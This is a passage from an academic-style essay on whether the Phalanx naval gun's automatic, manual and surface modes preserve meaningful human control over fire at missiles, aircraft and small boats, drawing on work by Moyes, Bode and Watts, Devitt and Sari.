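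In automatic mode, the three tests of motion are Phalanx's target profile. In surface mode it needs none, because the operator picks a particular boat and decides when to shoot. The video tracker complicates this a little because it can jump to another boat, but it starts from an object that a person has chosen. Changing the mode therefore moves the gun from one of Moyes's categories to the other.

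If the whole weapon were judged by the target that fits worst, Phalanx would seem more acceptable without its camera and surface mode, because its target set would be closer to missiles alone. But crews in manual mode would lose their only view of an aircraft before firing. Ships would also rely more on deck machine guns against boats, and gunners using those weapons have killed civilians by mistake.

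At least one government has described Phalanx partly in terms of who authorises fire. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for Britain's Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a person assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons in British operations. People also acquired the targets, except with a few "defensive anti-materiel systems" such as Phalanx, and even there "a human is required to authorise weapons release". The most important distinction here is whether that means approving each shot or switching on automatic mode, and his answer does not make this clear.

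The argument from modes refutes the claim that the premise no longer applies to the weapon, as long as the modes remain distinct. Critics can dispute that distinction in several ways.

### A setting can be changed

The choice of mode, the speed limits and the crew's orders keep the gun from firing automatically at boats and slow aircraft, and people can change all three. The public record describes no physical barrier to such fire.

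In Moyes's example, an anti-personnel mine goes off under a weight of more than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150. An anti-vehicle mine with a sensitive enough fuse also threatens people on foot, whatever its designers intended. Diplomats have already argued over such fuses in treaty talks. Similarly, a low enough minimum speed setting on Phalanx would bring helicopters and light aircraft into the target profile, and perhaps very fast boats.

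Sari gives a more recent example, the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets. According to the manufacturer, the user's own policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack another target if it cannot find the one assigned to it. The operator can therefore change which decisions are left to the machine without changing the design.

One answer is that most limits on weapons are rules rather than physical barriers. A crew could physically fire its five-inch gun at a ferry, yet the gun is generally considered acceptable. Article 36 also accepts that users may change a target profile between uses if the new profile has been approved for that system and the commander understands it. It would ban systems that change their own profiles, which Phalanx is not publicly reported to do.

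But the comparison with the five-inch gun is not quite fair, because a wrong speed limit on Phalanx endangers every aircraft that flies past until somebody notices, rather than the single target endangered by a wrong order to the five-inch gun. That justifies stricter control of settings than of single shots. A navy could, for instance, require the captain's approval to lower the minimum speed, record every change, and have the software reject surface contacts in automatic mode.

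This objection shows that accepting a mode means trusting rules that outsiders cannot inspect, since no public source gives the speed limits or the orders on when to use each mode. Someone could reasonably accept automatic mode in principle and still not know whether a particular ship was using it within those limits. The objection does not show that the premise fails for the whole weapon.

### Approval can become a formality

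Bode and Watts distinguish five levels of human control, adapted from Sharkey's work. At the highest level, people deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack. Further down, a program selects the target and a person must approve it. Below that, the person has only a limited time to veto the program's choice, and at the lowest level the person has no part in the attack. They argue that approval can become little more than a veto when time is short. In automatic mode, several close-in weapons in their catalogue, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

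The Tornado case suggests that a minute may not be enough either. The army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system. The crew also lacked the information and experience to overrule it.

The worry has since spread to other military systems. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI-driven systems until international rules are in place. Phalanx's "recommend fire" signal is based on much simpler tests and appears only for contacts approaching the ship. Still, the operator is in a similar position, approving a machine's selection with little independent evidence.

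This problem affects surface mode much less. The operator starts with a picture and picks the target, so control is close to the highest of the five levels. Bode and Watts set three requirements for meaningful control: the operator must understand how the system works and fails, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice of target. A trained operator facing one boat can probably meet the first two. The third hardly applies because the computer doesn't choose the target, although the operator still has to check that the tracker is following the right boat.

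In manual mode against a fast missile, by contrast, the operator would struggle to question the computer's choice. The operator's approval is therefore weakest as a check when the target best meets the other conditions. The objection is a good reason not to count manual mode as a strong safeguard, but it only slightly weakens the claim that surface mode keeps a person in control of fire at a single boat.

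Requiring human approval can also lead to worse decisions than automation. In January 2020 the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner that, according to Iran, they had mistaken for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to have met the computer's criteria. If they are right, the computer alone might not have fired. Anyone who defends Phalanx on the basis of its operator-controlled modes therefore has to show that people judge boats better than the computer would. They probably do, because speed and heading reveal little about a boat, but nobody has published a test of this.

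### Several attackers bring back the argument from time

An operator who has time to judge one boat may not have time to judge five, or even two drones if they are recognised late. Bode and Watts note that militaries automated air defence largely to track more targets, and to track them faster than people could by hand. The Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons likewise covers both saturation attacks and fast ones.

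The break-even formula shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose ten boats attack together, waiting for approval adds 30 percentage points to the chance that each boat hits the ship, and the hurried operator catches only 30 per cent of the mistakes that automatic fire would make. With the same 20 sailors and four people per boat, the break-even chance that a given boat is hostile falls from 90 per cent to about 17 per cent. In a war, the actual chance for each of ten boats racing towards a warship would probably be higher than that.

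The first of two good answers is that lack of time was only one of the conditions. A group of boats still has people in it, may resemble smugglers or fishermen, and is likely to be near other traffic. The formula also needs an estimate of how likely the boats are to be hostile. An officer can base that estimate on intelligence, warnings and the behaviour of the whole group, while the gun's tests use only motion. If the officer declares the formation hostile and the operator then fires at one boat after another, a person has still judged what the boats are. This is a weaker safeguard than judging each boat, but a much stronger one than relying on a speed limit.

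Second, automation may save fewer ships than the formula assumes. In the Naval Postgraduate School simulation, the cruiser usually failed to stop all fifty boats even without command delays. More guns, or helicopters that meet the boats farther out, would probably help more than automation.

The objection is stronger for drones. Attack drones carry no people, and a captain who is far from civil air routes and has cleared friendly aircraft from the area can be fairly confident that anything flying towards the ship is hostile. Automatic fire at slow targets would then meet the conditions about as well as automatic fire at missiles does, but it would not near an airport or an oil platform served by helicopters.

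This is the most serious objection to the argument from modes, because it gives a crew a good reason to move a target from the operator to the computer. The present division of targets could therefore fail in the kind of attack the Navy wanted the gun for, but the objection does not show that surface mode has already made the premise inapplicable.

### A crewed boat is "materiel", but its crew are people

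The Pentagon's 2023 exemption for defensive weapons covers "materiel targets", and a boat is materiel even if the gun kills everyone aboard. A navy could use this wording to argue that automatic fire at boats is no different in kind from automatic fire at missiles.

Campaigners' proposals do not fully close this gap. Moyes (2019) supports a ban on every system that uses sensors to identify people as targets. *Target profiles* distinguishes this from harm to people that results from how a system works. A profile built from a boat's speed and heading identifies a boat, so the ban would probably not cover it. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) stresses that a ban on targeting people would not be enough.

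Some of the targets Raytheon has listed for Phalanx tests are harder to classify. The rider makes up much of a jet ski's visible shape in a thermal image, so a profile that recognised that shape would identify a person and a machine together, while one that recognised a swimmer would identify a person. Neither case falls under the proposed ban while an operator chooses the target, but both would raise the question of whether the ban applied if the gun selected targets automatically.

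The ICRC (2026) also raises the practical concern that autonomous weapons aimed at people could strike fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The crew of a disabled boat could easily be in that position, and Phalanx's automatic kill assessment could not recognise hands raised in surrender.

There is a good argument that automatic fire at an enemy boat could be lawful, because the law of war has long allowed attacks on crewed warships and does not require separate approval for each sailor a homing torpedo might kill. But people were comfortable with automatic fire partly because there was nobody in the target, and the legal argument does not make that true of a crewed boat.

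The objection therefore shows that the missile premise can't be extended to crewed boats by calling them equipment. It does not affect surface mode, because there a person decides to fire on the people in the boat. It does apply to crewed jets in automatic mode, so firing on them needs a separate justification based on speed and their obvious military character.

### Has Phalanx lowered the standard of control?

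Bode and Watts make the fullest case that existing air defences have set a bad precedent. They catalogued 28 systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and examined five cases in which air defences shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as militaries hand tasks to machines, operators go from actively controlling a weapon to passively supervising it. The few tasks left to them are the hardest, such as noticing when the computer is wrong. In their view, militaries come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly debating it, and diplomats then try to define meaningful human control when a low standard already exists in practice.

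The evidence is good for the early steps, and the Patriot is the clearest example. Official figures indicated great success in automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, though a congressional inquiry later put the share of Scud missiles it had shot down at less than 9 per cent. Its reputation made the US Army confident enough to use less experienced crews and train them less, which contributed to the errors of 2003.

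The later steps depend more on inference. The catalogue describes what weapons can do, but it acknowledges that its entries are indicative and were compiled without knowledge of the rules of engagement. The campaigners' 2020 verdict on Phalanx shows that an existing weapon influenced where some people drew the line, but not that governments have lowered their standards for other weapons because of it.

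Practice can also become stricter. After the 2003 shootdowns, new rules required Patriot crews to get the air force's specific authorisation before engaging. An engineering psychologist who had long worked on the system complained that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time for the extra step.

The conditions nonetheless seem to be loosening. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) warns of a trend towards fewer constraints on where, and against what, militaries may use autonomous weapons. Sari expects such weapons to spread to more kinds of targets and places. In 2023, for example, the Pentagon extended its exemption to weapons that defend drones. The ICRC mentions swarms and artificial intelligence alongside this trend, and Sari points to better sensors and computing, but neither blames Phalanx.

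As a precedent, Block 1B supports more human control, because the Navy gave an operator charge of the targets that were hardest to identify. A government that cited it to justify automatic fire at boats would be citing a mode that an operator controls. But people may drop this distinction and say only that navies have used autonomous weapons safely since 1980. Those who then hear that Phalanx also shoots at boats may assume that it does so automatically.

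The claim about precedent is therefore plausible but unproven. The argument from modes can show that Phalanx is a bad precedent for automatic fire at boats, but people could still cite it as one. Navies could reduce that risk by publishing which kinds of target each mode may engage.

### Judging control at the level of command

Another response is that critics look for human control too late in the process. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, argues that the usual idea of a fully autonomous weapon is disconnected from how militaries plan and decide. On a warship, people choose the mode, the speed limits and the patrol area long before a contact appears.

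According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) suggests command as another way to frame it. Commanders would work through decisions in slowed-down simulations, then write an "advance control directive" for events too fast for human thought. This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what doctors should do if they can no longer decide for themselves. One of Devitt's examples is a countermeasure weapon firing at an incoming missile.

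Before signing such a directive, commanders would have to be confident that the system can identify legitimate targets and that people will be held accountable for its use. A captain could plausibly have that confidence about missiles on the open sea, but nobody could have it about small boats in a busy strait, because the gun cannot automatically tell an attacker from a smuggler. Devitt's proposal therefore supports automatic mode against missiles but not against boats.

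In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) build on mission command, the military practice of giving subordinates a purpose and limits and letting them choose the method. They argue that direct control loses the speed that makes autonomous systems useful. They also reject the idea that autonomy leaves nobody responsible, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment.

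In their invented example, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to ask before making any change that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle cannot reach the commander by radio, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves it afterwards.

This example doesn't apply well to a gun. A commander can approve a detour after the vehicle has taken it, but later approval can't undo a mistaken burst of fire. The vehicle also exceeded its limit to serve the purpose of the mission, whereas a ship's crew needs Phalanx to stay within its limits even when that means losing a target. Fixed tests and a speed limit make Phalanx less adaptable than the vehicle, but they help a captain foresee what it will do once switched on.

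In Sari's account of the law, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the intended one. With an automatic weapon, a captain can decide in advance that a whole class of objects, such as enemy missiles, is lawful to attack. The weapon still has to confirm that a particular object belongs to that class, so switching it on does not complete the duty. But whether a small boat is a lawful target at all may depend on what it does in the last minute before the gun fires.

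Bode and Watts would not accept command decisions as a substitute for control at the moment of use, which they regard as decisive. They want international law to require that operators can scrutinise the machine's choice of target. Applied strictly, that requirement would rule out automatic fire at a supersonic missile, because operators cannot scrutinise the choice in the few seconds available. A navy could keep that defence only if the law accepted the captain's earlier decision instead. For missiles, that decision is sound because an incoming missile will not become a civilian object in its last minute.
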